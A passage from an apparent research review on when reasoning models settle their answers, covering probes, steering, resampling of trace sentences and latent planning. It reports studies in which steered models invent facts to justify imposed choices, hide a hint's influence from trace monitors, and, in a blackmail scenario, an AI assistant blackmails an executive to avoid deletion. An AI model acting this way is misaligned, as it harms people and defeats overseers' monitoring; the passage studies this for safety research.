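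Steering could reverse a decision even when the early probe reading was confident. When a user asked for a unisex salon in Pleasanton, the probe put the probability of a tool call at 0.9992. Under steering, the model questioned whether it also needed the name of the state, reasoned for nearly three times as long, and asked for more details instead of calling the tool. In another case, a user asked about the weather in Quintana Roo. The steered model raised a similar doubt, because Quintana Roo is a state and the tool seemed to require a city, but it still made the call.

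To see how the written reasoning changed, the team had GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 compare each steered trace with the unsteered one and assign it to one of six categories. The two judges agreed on the category for 161 induced calls. In 108 of these, the model invented facts, default values or user wishes to support the call. In another 48, it noticed an obstacle but dismissed it on weak grounds, as in the "Baby Shark" case.

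By contrast, 61 of the 88 prevented calls on which the judges agreed mainly showed long hedging or wavering between actions. The task may explain much of this contrast, because a model that calls a tool without a required detail has to make the detail up, while a model that declines a call only has to raise doubts. In both cases, though, the text often supported a choice that the researchers had imposed, and a monitor reading only the trace would find no mention of the real cause.

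### Yes-or-no answers

*Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026), earlier titled *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, reports similar experiments on answers. The researchers used five instruction-following models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. For each of four tasks, they computed a difference-of-means direction from 500 examples and tested it on another 500. The pre-generation position was the colon at the end of "Let's think step by step:".

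The table gives the range of AUROC over the five models, and the average change in accuracy when the models reasoned before answering.

| Task | AUROC before reasoning | Change in accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 0.988 to 1.000 | +1.2 |
| Judging social behaviour | 0.993 to 0.998 | −0.2 |
| Judging statements about sport | 0.808 to 0.961 | +9.4 |
| Logical deduction | 0.688 to 0.878 | +9.7 |

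Cox and colleagues conclude that models work out the answers to logical deduction problems during the reasoning, which is why the early probes do badly there. The averages broadly support this, but reasoning helped almost as much on sport, where the probes did much better. Within logical deduction, the pattern is reversed, with the best probe (0.878) on Gemma 2 9B, which gained 24.2 points from reasoning, and the worst (0.688) on Gemma 2 2B, which gained nothing.

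One possible reason is that the smaller model was partly guessing. It got about 62% of these two-option problems right with or without reasoning, and the researchers sampled its tokens with some randomness. No probe can predict a guess the model hasn't made yet. A low AUROC can therefore mean that the model decides later, or that the answer depends partly on chance.

The researchers then steered along each direction, at strengths up to 20, on questions that the model had originally answered correctly. They report that this flipped more than half of the answers. A model reduced to guessing on a two-option question would also flip about half of its answers, so the result needs a control. The researchers used a random vector for each question, perpendicular to v and of the same length. These vectors also flipped answers, but their effect tended to level off at around 50%. Steering along v was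 more effective for every model and task, and the gap was clearest in the two largest models, which random vectors disturbed less.

GPT-5-mini then classified the traces in which steering had produced a wrong answer. In some, the model invented a premise from which the wrong answer followed. One model justified "telling on people" by equating it with whistleblowing and calling it commendable. In others, the premises were right but the conclusion didn't follow. One model correctly deduced that a sports car was older than the jeep and the wagon, then accepted the statement that it was the newest. A third group had both false premises and a conclusion that didn't follow from them.

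Cox and colleagues argue that the invented premises are evidence against steering having simply broken the model's reasoning, since choosing a falsehood that supports a given conclusion takes some skill. This is reasonable for the traces with invented premises, but they were a minority. In a random sample of 200 classified traces that the team rechecked, 47 had originally been labeled as belonging to this group, 40 as having correct premises, and 108 as having neither sound premises nor a valid conclusion. Incoherent traces also became more common as steering got stronger. A general breakdown in reasoning therefore probably explains many of the flips, though it can't explain the advantage over random vectors.

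An appendix repeats the experiments on a reasoning model, gpt-oss-20b, with much weaker results. The early probes performed worse than in the other models on every task except anachronisms, where AUROC still exceeded 0.9. Steering flipped only slightly more answers than random vectors did, even on anachronisms. The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning makes reasoning models depend more on the text they write.

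That may be right, but gpt-oss-20b is also a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its components. Esakkiraja and colleagues left the same model out of their steering experiments because they thought this design needed a different steering technique. The two reasoning models they did steer responded well. Failing to steer one model with an unusual architecture is therefore weak evidence about reasoning models in general. It is stronger evidence that a probe can predict an answer well from a direction even when steering along that direction barely changes the answer.

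### A decision or a property of the question?

On the tool-call benchmarks, the probes could plausibly be reading something about the prompt instead of a decision. In the BFCL test, requests that call for a tool and requests that don't come from different collections, so any difference in style between the collections would help the probe. Some When2Call prompts offer no tools at all. A classifier given only the text of the prompts would show how well such cues predict the decision, but Esakkiraja and colleagues don't report one.

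*Why2Speak* does compare its probe with a classifier that uses only the text, for a model deciding whether to speak up in a conversation or stay silent. Before reasoning, the probe's AUROC was 0.664 and the classifier's was 0.631, a difference smaller than the uncertainty in either number. A second set of probes read what kind of help the conversation needed, such as correcting a fact or defining a term. This was easiest to read before the reasoning and became harder to read as it went on, while the decision to speak became readable only near the end. The early activations seem to have contained a description of the situation but no decision about what to do.

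The result was different for a separate version of the model, which the researchers had fine-tuned to give its decision without reasoning. On that version, the probe reached 0.997 and the text-only classifier reached 0.621. So the text alone doesn't always explain the probe's score, and researchers can't tell whether it does without running this control.

The same problem arises when probes predict whether a model will succeed. In *Knowing Before Saying*, Afzal, Matthes and colleagues (2025) had Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B solve problems from three mathematics collections, then trained a small neural network to predict from the activations whether each solution would be correct. Half of the solutions were correct, so guessing would score 50%. Before the first token, the network was 60.0 to 76.4% accurate. BERT, a small language model given only the text of the question, was 53.5 to 69.1%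 accurate.

On matching datasets, predictions from the activations beat predictions from the question's text by 1.6 to 7.3 percentage points. Each dataset had about 1,000 test questions, so the smallest of these gaps could be chance. The activations probably contain some extra information, but most of what the probe could predict could also be predicted from the question's wording.

The probe's accuracy over time also suggests that it may be estimating difficulty, at least on some problems. For Llama-3.1-8B on olympiad problems, accuracy was 76.4% before the reasoning and 75.9% after all of it. An estimate of difficulty would stay steady like this, since the question doesn't change while the model works. On AQuA, a set of multiple-choice algebra problems, accuracy did rise over the trace, from 60.0% to 69.4% for Llama and from 64.7% to 80.2% for Mistral. The researchers also cut off every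 solution at 512 tokens, so some of the failures may be unfinished solutions, which a probe could have predicted from how long the question would take.

*Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reports that a probe of the model's activations predicted success with an AUROC of 0.84 after four reasoning tokens. Among questions of similar difficulty, the probe's accuracy stayed nearly constant as the trace grew, and it was higher for easy questions than for hard ones. The researchers conclude that the activations reflect how easy the question is as well as the model's confidence.

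The anachronism results are harder to dismiss in this way. Qwen 2.5 3B got 78.8% of those questions right, so a probe that detected only whether a sentence really contained an anachronism would disagree with the model on the rest. The AUROC of such a yes-or-no signal is the average of the share of the model's "yes" answers that are right and the share of its "no" answers that are right. At least one of these shares can't exceed 78.8%, so the AUROC can't exceed (0.788 + 1)/2, or about 0.89. The probe's AUROC was 0.996. Unless many of the errors were replies that the researchers couldn't parse, the probe must have picked up either the model's own judgement, including its mistakes, or some feature of the sentences that misled the model.

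Cox and colleagues think their probes recover concepts like plausibility, and that once such a concept is active for a given question, the answer follows. When they converted their directions into the words each one made most likely, they tended to find general concepts such as "impossible" instead of answer labels. An active concept nearly settles the answer to a question about anachronisms, but it settles less about a tool call, because a model that has represented that no tool fits can still refuse, ask a question or misuse a tool.

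A probe may find a real signal about the answer at a position where that signal doesn't control the output. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) studied multiple-choice questions by taking the part of the activation that a probe reads in one run and copying it into another. Probes could decode information about the answer at the end of the list of options, but replacing it there did not determine what the model wrote. The replacement worked only at the last token before the answer. Steering at every position would change both places at once, so it couldn't reveal this difference.

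### Changing only the last prompt token

The steering results are equally compatible with three explanations. A decision may exist before the reasoning and carry through it, steering may shift each sentence slightly until the trace reaches a different conclusion, or steering may change the answer directly. Cox and colleagues acknowledge the last possibility. They added the vector at every token after the prompt, including those that state the answer, and write that they remain agnostic about whether this changed an earlier commitment. They suggest stopping the steering before the final answer and leave that test to future work.

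*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) used steering to induce states such as fear and measured how models chose between risky options. In several tasks, steering only the reasoning shifted the choices about as much as steering everything the model wrote, so shifting those choices didn't require steering the final answer directly. But the experiment steered the whole reasoning trace, so it can't isolate the effect of the model's state before the first token.

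To isolate it, researchers would have to change the activation at the pre-generation position, t₀, and nowhere else:

h′(t₀) = h(t₀) + αv, and h′(t) = h(t) at every other position t

The model would then reason freely. If steering changed its tool call or answer much more often than an unrelated vector of the same length did, the early state would be a cause of the decision. The researchers would also need repeated unsteered runs, because random sampling alone changes some decisions.

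A negative result would be harder to interpret, because the edit may just have been too weak. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, derive a rough conversion. A later token draws on each earlier position i with some attention weight a_i. Suppose the usual method adds the vector with strength λ at a set of positions. An edit at a single position j has a similar immediate effect if its strength is

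β* = λ × (sum of a_i over all the steered positions) / a_j

If 128 positions each receive a strength of 0.1 and all have equal weight, a single edit needs a strength of 12.8 to match them. The formula covers one attention computation with everything else held fixed, so it can only suggest a starting point. The difference in published settings is smaller but still large. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) used a maximum strength of 3 when steering every token, but 50 for a Gemma model and 80 for a Llama model when steering only the last prompt token. Repeating an all-token experiment at one position without increasing the strength would therefore tell us very little.

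Neither of the two main steering studies ran this experiment. The closest published test appears to be Zhu and Zhu's, from October 2026. They steered four Qwen3 and OLMo 3 models for a short span starting at the last prompt token, and sometimes at that token alone. A single edit often had much of the same effect as steering throughout, and it did less damage to the models' general abilities. This was tested on refusal of harmful requests, sentiment, politeness and answer format. In the formatting tasks, the models reasoned through a mathematics problem before they had to give the answer either in a box or as plain text. The edit still influenced the format of the answer, long after the steering had ended.

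So the state at one position before the reasoning can affect what happens at the end of it. But the format of an answer is a special case, because reasoning often gives the model a reason to change its answer, while nothing in the solution to a mathematics problem gives it a reason to change the format. The researchers also counted unchanged mathematical accuracy as a success, so they were looking for edits that don't change the answers.

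*Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) is closer in subject. For each tool, the researchers averaged the activations at the last prompt token over a few requests, then used the difference between two tools' averages as a steering vector. Adding this vector to a new request's activation switched the call to the intended tool for 56 to 78% of held-out tool pairs, across eight models. They describe this as editing the choice before generation. However, at least one of the eight, Gemma 3 4B, isn't a reasoning model, and switching a call that comes almost immediately is much easier than switching one that comes after several hundred tokens of reasoning.

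Even a successful edit at t₀ could work in two ways. The altered activation stays available throughout the trace, so later tokens can keep drawing on it. Or the edit may change only the first few words, and the rest follows from them. In an example from Zhu and Zhu, a model steered at the last prompt token began its reply with "Sorry" and went on to refuse. This fits either explanation, and they say their experiments can't separate the two. *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (2026) shows how much the first word can shift. In Llama-3.1-8B, the most likely first tokens on school mathematics problems were numbers and symbols, as if the model were about to answer at once. Steering at the first step moved it towards working through the problem instead.

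Researchers could separate the two routes by making the edit, letting the model write its first sentence, and then removing the edit and recomputing all the activations from the text. If the changed decision persisted, the sentence would be enough to maintain it. If the model went back to its original decision, the change must have depended on the altered activation.

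## Resampling and altering sentences to find which ones matter

Researchers can use resampling to measure how much the first sentence of a trace affects the outcome. The method works just as well for later sentences, so it can also help show whether the opening has more influence than the middle.

### Comparing runs with and without a sentence

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, use resampling to measure the influence of one sentence at a time:

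1. They let the model write a full trace and pick a sentence S.
2. They keep the text up to and including S, and have the model continue to a final answer 100 times.
3. They go back to the point just before S and again have the model continue 100 times, so that it writes a new sentence in place of S.
4. From these runs, they discard the ones in which the new sentence means much the same as S. To judge this, they use an embedding model, which turns sentences into vectors that lie close together when the meanings are similar.
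5. They compare how often each final answer occurs with S and without it.

Even "without S", the model writes something at that point, so the comparison is between S and the other things it might have written there, not between S and a gap in the trace.

Here is an invented example with two possible answers, A and B:

| Runs | Number | Ending in A | Ending in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| With S | 100 | 80 | 20 |
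| Without S, all runs | 100 | 35 | 65 |
| Without S, new sentence similar to S | 30 | 24 | 6 |
| Without S, new sentence different from S | 70 | 11 | 59 |

Before any filtering, S raises the share of runs ending in A from 35% to 80%. With 100 runs on each side, the margin of error on this difference is about 12 points, so the effect is real. But in 30 of the runs without S, the model wrote nearly the same sentence again. Only 16% of the other 70 ended in A, so the unfiltered comparison understates the effect of S.

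To summarise the comparison in one number, Bogdan and colleagues use the KL divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. With the sum taken over all possible answers a,

importance(S) = Σ p_without(a) × ln[p_without(a) / p_with(a)]

For the unfiltered runs this gives 0.35 × ln(0.35/0.80) + 0.65 × ln(0.65/0.20), or about 0.48. For the filtered runs it is about 0.96. The number doesn't show which answer S favours or whether that answer is correct. It also becomes unreliable when few runs pass the filter, and Bogdan and colleagues give fewer than ten as an example.

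Looking at which sentences tend to appear in traces with a given answer can be badly misleading, though it would take much less compute than resampling. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) had Qwen3-8B decide whether to interview job candidates. When a trace contained the sentence "Therefore, the answer is no", the decision was no 99% of the time. Yet the sentence had almost no influence, because the earlier text had already led the model to that answer.

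Resampling takes a lot of compute, though. Generating 100 continuations from every sentence of a trace with 144 sentences and about 4,200 tokens takes roughly 30 million tokens, if the average continuation is half as long as the trace. Macar and colleagues therefore consider the method better suited to studying traces afterwards than to monitoring a model as it runs.

### Plans, doubts and calculations

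Bogdan and colleagues resampled traces from a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. They chose ten hard mathematics problems that the model solved in 25 to 75% of attempts, and took one correct and one incorrect trace for each. The traces averaged 144 sentences. They left out everything after the point where more than 98% of continuations gave the same answer, since no sentence there could make much difference.

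GPT-4o then sorted the sentences into eight categories by their role in the reasoning. Calculations were the most common, at 33%, followed by recalled facts (20%), plans (16%) and expressions of uncertainty, including backtracking (14%). On average, plans and expressions of uncertainty influenced the final answer more than calculations and recalled facts did. The researchers found the same pattern in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. A plan here means a written sentence such as "I'll solve this by applying the area formula", not a plan held in the activations.

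Forced answers gave a different ranking, with calculations at the top. The two results are compatible, because a calculation often supplies the number the model needs to answer at once, so a forced answer changes when the calculation appears. But once the model has chosen a method, it usually does the same calculation in every continuation. Resampling therefore gives high scores to sentences where the model could easily have taken a different approach, and low scores to steps that are necessary but predictable.

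One of the problems asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first reasons that each of the five digits takes four bits, which gives 20. The correct answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary and takes only three bits. The share of continuations reaching 19 falls steadily over sentences 6 to 12. In sentence 13, the model suggests converting the number to decimal first, and the share rises sharply. When the researchers resampled that sentence, some replacements also proposed converting to decimal and led to 19, while others, such as a remark that 6 is 0110 in binary, led to a wrong answer.

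Forcing answers did not reveal the importance of sentence 13, presumably because the model had not yet done the conversion and could give only its wrong answer. Sentence 13 also left the answer open. The model calculated 19 at sentence 41, identified the conflict with 20, redid the arithmetic and had still not settled which was right at sentence 71. The continuations did not all agree on 19 until after sentence 73. A sentence can therefore strongly influence the outcome long before the commitment point.

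Bogdan and colleagues also used two measures based on the model's internal workings. The first uses attention heads, the components that set how much each token draws on earlier ones. In some heads, later text attends mostly to a few sentences. These "receiver heads" attended most to plans, expressions of uncertainty and self-checks.

To test whether the receiver heads matter, the researchers switched off 512 of the model's 1,920 heads. Accuracy fell from 64% to 28% when they chose the strongest receiver heads and to 37% when they chose other heads from the same layers. This suggests that receiver heads contribute more to the reasoning than other heads, although a model missing a quarter of its heads may not work as it normally does.

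The other internal measure blocks all attention to one sentence and records how much the model's predictions for later tokens change. Unlike resampling, it is meant to capture only one sentence's direct effect on another, excluding effects that pass through the sentences between them.

The three measures agree less closely than the paper's emphasis on their consistency suggests. Sentences that received more attention from receiver heads tended to have more influence on later sentences under resampling, but the average correlation was only 0.22. The average correlation between blocked attention and resampling was 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Noise in the resampling lowers these correlations somewhat. Self-checks received a lot of attention but had relatively little influence on the final answer. The measures support the same broad claim about plans and uncertainty, but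 they often differ on which individual sentences matter.

### Where the influential sentences fall

The sentences that Bogdan and colleagues found influential don't cluster at one point in the trace. Sentences that restate the problem come about a tenth of the way through on average and have moderate to high influence. Self-checks mostly come in the second half and have less influence. Statements of the final answer come about nine tenths of the way through and have the least.

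These averages could reflect position, function or both, because a model has to restate a problem early and state its answer late. Individual cases are more helpful. Sentence 13 in the binary-digits problem comes about 18% of the way through the 74 sentences before the answer settled. In a problem about counting the digits in page numbers, one influential sentence comes much later, at sentence 83, where the model decides to check the hundreds place again "just to be thorough". This decision raised the probability of a sentence resembling its final answer, at sentence 90, by 41 percentage points. That figure measures similarity of wording, so the model may often have reached the same answer without the check and stated it differently.

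The results also depend on the choice of problems. The model solved each of the ten between 25 and 75% of the time, so something in each trace had to determine whether the answer was right. If the model always answered a question the same way, resampling would find no influential sentences.

### Plans that come back after deletion

Replacing a sentence doesn't necessarily remove its idea, because the model may write the same thing two sentences later. If it does, the outcome will barely change, and the original sentence will look unimportant even when its idea is essential.

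Macar and colleagues address this by measuring *resilience*, the number of times they have to intervene before an idea stops reappearing. They resample from the sentence and search the new continuation for the closest match to the original. If the match is close enough, they add one to the count and resample from there, repeating this until no close match appears. They then calculate the sentence's effect using only the runs where the idea never reappears.

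In the invented example, suppose the idea returns later in 30 of the 70 runs where the model wrote a different sentence, and 9 of those 30 end in A. The idea never appears in the other 40 runs, and only 2 of those (5%) end in A. Using only these 40 runs for the comparison raises the importance from 0.96 to about 1.34.

The researchers tested this on a blackmail scenario adapted from *Agentic Misalignment* by Lynch and colleagues (2025). In the scenario, an AI assistant named Alex reads company emails and learns that Kyle, the new chief technology officer, is having an affair and will wipe Alex at five o'clock. For each of four open reasoning models, the team took 20 traces that ended in blackmail and resampled every sentence 100 times.

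Plans to blackmail Kyle were hard to remove, and removing them had a comparatively large effect. Statements of self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", were the least resilient in all four models, disappearing after about one to four rounds. Their importance was only 0.001 to 0.003, which for two equally likely outcomes is a shift of about 2 to 4 percentage points. Inserting extra self-preservation statements into the traces also had almost no effect on the blackmail rate.

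Part of the result for plans may come from the method. Whether an idea returns depends on where the trace goes after the resampled sentence. If the model starts drafting a polite appeal to the board, it has no reason to mention a plan for blackmail, and the run will end without blackmail. The researchers keep only the runs in which the plan never appears, so they also select runs that were heading elsewhere anyway, which would exaggerate the effect of plans. Before the correction for returning ideas, all sentence categories had fairly similar importance.

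The same bias makes the self-preservation result more convincing, because the method tends to inflate effects and this one was still tiny. The labelling rules also favoured this category by counting plans that emphasised survival as self-preservation.

However, the result concerns what the model writes, not its motives. The emails already tell the model that it faces deletion, and it can attend to them throughout the trace, so removing a sentence about survival leaves the reason for that sentence in place. Macar and colleagues call this a null finding and say it isn't definitive evidence about whether current models act to preserve themselves. The result does suggest that a monitor looking for talk of survival would focus on sentences that contribute little to the decision.

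### Why handwritten sentences mislead

Many experiments on reasoning traces insert text that the model did not write, such as Cox and colleagues' planted mistakes and Dalton's worked solutions with wrong sums. Macar and colleagues tested whether edits like these accurately measure a sentence's influence.

The researchers inserted sentences that might discourage harmful behaviour, for example by expressing doubt, raising an ethical concern or proposing an alternative. They wrote some by hand and took others from other models or from a different trace by the same model. For comparison, they had the model generate many candidate sentences at the same point in its own trace and kept the ones with the intended meaning.

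In the blackmail scenario and a related whistleblowing scenario, the sentences taken from elsewhere mostly had effects near zero. Sentences that the model generated at that point in the trace had much larger effects, and some eliminated the behaviour. In one blackmail trace, the researchers inserted "Actually, I'm not sure about this" after a sentence about Kyle's passcode, and the model continued as before. In another, while considering whether someone else might use the passcode, the model generated "However, that's speculative" and moved on to a different plan, emailing the board about strategic risks.

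The model's own sentences may have worked better than handwritten ones because they were more relevant. In the examples, the handwritten sentence could appear anywhere, while "speculative" is an objection to the plan under discussion. The experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of relevance from the effect of who wrote the sentence.

Handwritten sentences and the model's own also differed less in their immediate effects than in their effects on the outcome. In the blackmail scenario, the model changed its plan right after 65% of handwritten insertions and 67% of its own. Perhaps the model soon returned to its earlier plan after a handwritten sentence.

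An appendix reports that on mathematics problems the model ignored 9% of handwritten sentences and 32% of those it had generated itself, the reverse of the pattern for blackmail. Handwritten edits are therefore not always too weak to affect the model. But a model overriding an inserted sentence is poor evidence that nothing at that point in the trace could have changed its decision.

### Wrong first steps

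Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, argue that the first step of a trace influences the answer more than any other step. They studied two models, Qwen3-8B and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, and sampled 64 traces for each of 60 competition mathematics questions.

In one experiment, researchers forced the model to answer after the first step of its reasoning. When that answer was wrong, the accuracy of the final answer after the full trace was 40% lower on average. Across all questions, the correlation between a correct early answer and a correct final answer was 0.60. Some of this correlation must come from question difficulty, because both answers are more likely to be right on an easy question. But when the researchers split the questions into three levels of difficulty, they still found drops of 33 to 43%, so difficulty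 probably doesn't explain all of it.

The larger problem is that the first step can be very long. Liao and colleagues end it where the model first begins a passage with "Alternatively", a word that often marks a change of approach, so it can include a restatement of the problem, a plan, pages of calculation and an answer. A set of flawed first steps that the team collected from the 7-billion-parameter model ranged from 344 to 3,928 tokens and averaged 1,355, or about 46 sentences at the sentence length in Bogdan's traces. The correlation therefore shows only that the answer from a model's first attempt often matches its final answer, not that the opening sentences fix the outcome.

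Liao and colleagues also found that the first step resembles the final written solution more closely than later steps do. This could easily be because both restate the problem. In the example they print, the final solution starts by listing the side lengths of the triangle in the question.

Their most striking result comes from altering a correct solution and supplying it as the first step:

| Model | Accuracy with the correct step | Accuracy with the altered step |
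|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 94.8% | 28.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 71.4% | 37.0% |

However, the researchers made the supplied step from the conclusion that the model writes after it finishes reasoning, not from a real first step. They removed the lines that present the answer and placed the rest at the start of a new trace. For the altered version, they changed the remaining mentions of the answer by 1 or 10. In the printed example, the solution correctly derives m = 100 and n = 13, then gives m + n as 103 instead of 113. The researchers then added the word "Alternatively" and let the model continue.

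So the models received a nearly complete solution with one wrong number at the end, and often failed to correct it. This weakness agrees with Dalton's results on addition, but it doesn't show that the beginning of a trace is special. To show that, the researchers would have to insert the same altered solution halfway through a trace and find that it did less damage there.

The 7-billion-parameter model wrote only about 1,100 tokens after the altered step, while Qwen3-8B wrote about 8,100. The smaller model probably accepted the solution after a brief check in most cases. Qwen3-8B seems to have re-examined the problem far more, and its accuracy fell by about half as many points as the smaller model's.

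Flawed steps written by a model did much less harm. The team built a test called LaBoR from 53 questions, each with a flawed first step written by the 7-billion-parameter model. They kept only steps from which two DeepSeek-trained models had failed to recover, then gave them to eight open models. Accuracy fell by only 3.7 to 11.4 percentage points in seven of the eight, or about two to six questions. The eighth and best-performing model, Qwen3-235B, did equally well with and without the flawed step. The questions were hard enough that the models often failed even without the flawed step, which limits how far accuracy could fall. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that an early mistake usually decides the outcome.

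Liao and colleagues also used the start of the trace to save computing time. They had a model begin 64 traces for a question, stopped each after 512 tokens, and used a separate reward model to score the beginnings. They continued only the 16 with the best scores and took the most common final answer. Across four models and four benchmarks, this was about as accurate as completing all 64 traces and used less than 30% of the tokens. Stopping after 256 tokens gave worse results, probably because the reward model had too little reasoning to score.

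This early pruning is useful in practice, but equal accuracy doesn't by itself show that the first 512 tokens predict success, because a vote among 16 randomly chosen traces can also come close to a vote among 64. Most of the saving comes from completing a quarter as many traces.

### First guesses that fade

*The First Impression Problem* (Dang, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies the influence of a guess that the model forms from the question alone. To find this guess, the researchers made reasoning models skip their reasoning and answer each question 64 times. On a letter-counting task, DeepSeek-R1's most common guess was correct for 56% of questions, compared with 99% for its answers after reasoning. On the AIME 2024 mathematics test, reasoning raised its accuracy from 3% to 77%. The first guess therefore can't have fixed the final answer in most cases where the guess was wrong.

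To see how the guess loses its influence, Dang and colleagues took 100 counting questions on which a 14-billion-parameter model tended to guess 2 but later reached the correct answer, 3. They made the model answer after each sentence of its reasoning. On average, the preference for 2 was no longer visible after one step, in which the model spelled out the word. The preference faded more gradually where it was strongest at first.

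All 100 of these traces ended in the right answer, so they show how a guess fades but not how often one persists. Another experiment gives some idea of how much a guess can affect the outcome. The researchers trained the model on statements such as "There are 3 letters 'r' in the word 'strawberry'", some true and some false, and then tested it on the same words. Compared with training on statements about other words, false statements lowered accuracy after reasoning from 89.5% to 83.4%, while true statements raised it from 67.0% to 76.6%. These effects are modest and may overstate the influence of the first guess, because the training could also have changed what the model recalled later in its reasoning.

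The guess had a clearer effect on how long the model reasoned. Traces were 21 to 43% longer in the half of questions where the guess was further from the final answer. When Dang and colleagues removed the question from the prompt after the model had first worked out an answer, the remaining reasoning became 31 to 54% shorter. Accuracy fell only a little on the counting tasks and rose somewhat on the harder ones. They think the model returns to its first guess whenever it looks back at the question. But the model would also need the question for an ordinary check of its work, so the shorter traces don't prove that the guess was responsible.

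### Position or function?

Later reasoning usually overrides a guess made without any working, but it is much less likely to overturn an answer that comes with a complete solution. Both can appear at the very start of a trace, but they differ in whether they give the model something it can build on or simply accept.

Macar's job-candidate experiment also supports the view that what a sentence does matters more than where it appears. For all eight résumés, a reminder in the trace that the question was only whether to interview the candidate made a yes more likely, by 1.2 to 7.5 percentage points. The smallest effects could be noise, since stating the candidate's name changed the rate by −2.6 to +1.5 points. But the consistent direction makes sense, because the reminder lowers the standard the candidate has to meet.

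What a sentence does therefore predicts its influence better than where it appears. Sentences that choose a method, question a result or redefine the task tend to matter more than sentences that carry out a choice already made. Position matters mainly because a new plan can change the outcome at any point before the answer settles, but can change little afterwards. This fits Scalena's finding that wrong numbers before the commitment boundary disrupted the answer more than wrong numbers after it. The evidence isn't conclusive, because none of these studies placed the same sentence early in some traces and late in others before the answer settled.

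Some influences on a model's answer are spread across many sentences of its reasoning. Macar and colleagues gave a DeepSeek-trained model multiple-choice questions with a hint that a professor favoured a particular wrong answer. They selected 40 traces in which the model chose that answer without mentioning the hint. They then removed the hint from the prompt and had the model continue each trace from its first sentence, then from its first two, and so on, 100 times from each point. The share of continuations ending in the hinted answer usually rose gradually as they supplied more of the trace. The hint seems to have affected many small choices, such as which facts the model recalled and whether it reconsidered. In its hinted traces, the model wrote "Wait" 30% less often. A monitor reading such a trace might find no sentence worth flagging, even though the trace as a whole leads to the wrong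 answer.

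## How far ahead models plan, and when decisions form late

The plans that Bogdan's team found influential were written sentences, which anyone reading the trace can see. A model could also hold a plan in its activations without writing it down. Probes can often recover information about later text from activations, but that alone doesn't show that the model has a plan.

### When an early signal counts as a plan

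Suppose a model always counts 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict the tenth number from the activations at the first, yet the model needs no plan to keep adding 2. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, use this example to argue that researchers should define planning by what a representation causes. They say that a model plans only if its activations represent a later word or concept in a way that meets two conditions:

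- Forward planning: the representation causes the model to produce that word or concept at some point after the next token.
- Backward planning: the representation also causes the model to write a lead-up that the word or concept fits.

When a model writes the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin", it may represent Austin as soon as it reads "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later. That would be forward planning but not backward planning, because the model would write "is" whatever the capital was.

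The rhyming experiment by Lindsey and colleagues meets both conditions. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". At the line break, the model's activations already represented both "rabbit" and "habit". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the line ended in "a powerful habit" instead. The change in the rhyme word shows forward planning, and the change in the words before it, from ones that suit a rabbit to ones that suit a habit, shows backward planning. The suppression was necessary because finding "rabbit" at the line break with a probe would not have established either.

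Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, turn a similar definition into a test that they can run on many prompts. It checks whether a model is planning for a later token while it chooses the next one:

1. They break the activations into features, which are directions that each tend to respond to one concept, and keep the ones that contribute to the choice of the next token.
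2. They look for features that make a token from later in the output more likely.
3. They suppress those features and let the model write on. The model was planning if the next token changes, at least one token in between changes, and the later token no longer appears.

The researchers call it improvisation if suppressing the features has an effect only immediately before the later token. They leave a case undecided if the later token already appears in the prompt or if the suppression makes the model write nonsense.

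This test is stricter than a probe, but it can only find plans for a particular token. A plan to mislead someone could lead to many different wordings, so researchers could suppress the plan without making any single token disappear.

### How far ahead the plans reach

A model's planning horizon is how far ahead it plans. It was one line of verse in the rhyming experiment, and smaller models do worse on the same task. Gemma-2-2B, a 2-billion-parameter model, completed the carrot couplet with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", but Nainani and colleagues found no features that passed their test. The features for "habit" affected the output only just before that word, so the model seems to have chosen its rhyme only at that point.

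The same model sometimes planned when it wrote code. In one task, it had to sort a list of pairs by the second item in each pair. It wrote a comma after the name of the list, which leaves room for an instruction about how to sort, and eight tokens later it wrote the "1" that selects the second item. When the researchers suppressed the features for "1", the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and its code failed the task's tests. The model improvised on similar tasks, and sometimes on neighbouring tokens of the same program.

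Hanna and Ameisen tested planning in Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. To continue "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an" rather than "a", a model has to anticipate "accountant", which takes only a very short plan. The 14-billion-parameter model chose "an" correctly in over 80% of such cases, while the two smallest models always wrote "a". Switching off the features for the coming noun made the correct "an" less likely, and amplifying them made it more likely. Some of the smaller models calculated how many dogs were left but didn't use the answer to plan the verb, and wrote "there are 1 dog".

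At the end of a couplet's first line, the researchers suppressed the features for the original rhyme and amplified those for a different one. The larger models then ended the second line on the new rhyme up to about 40% of the time. Even without steering, the 14-billion-parameter model rhymed correctly only about 60% of the time, so this result is good evidence of forward planning.

To test backward planning, they removed the last word from both the line written under steering and the original line, then asked the steered model to finish each. It produced the new rhyme about equally often in both cases, so it had apparently not worded the steered line to prepare for that rhyme. The test may understate backward planning because the features represented sounds such as "-ayed", not whole words. A line that can end in "laid", "stayed" or "afraid" needs less preparation than one that must end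 in "rabbit".

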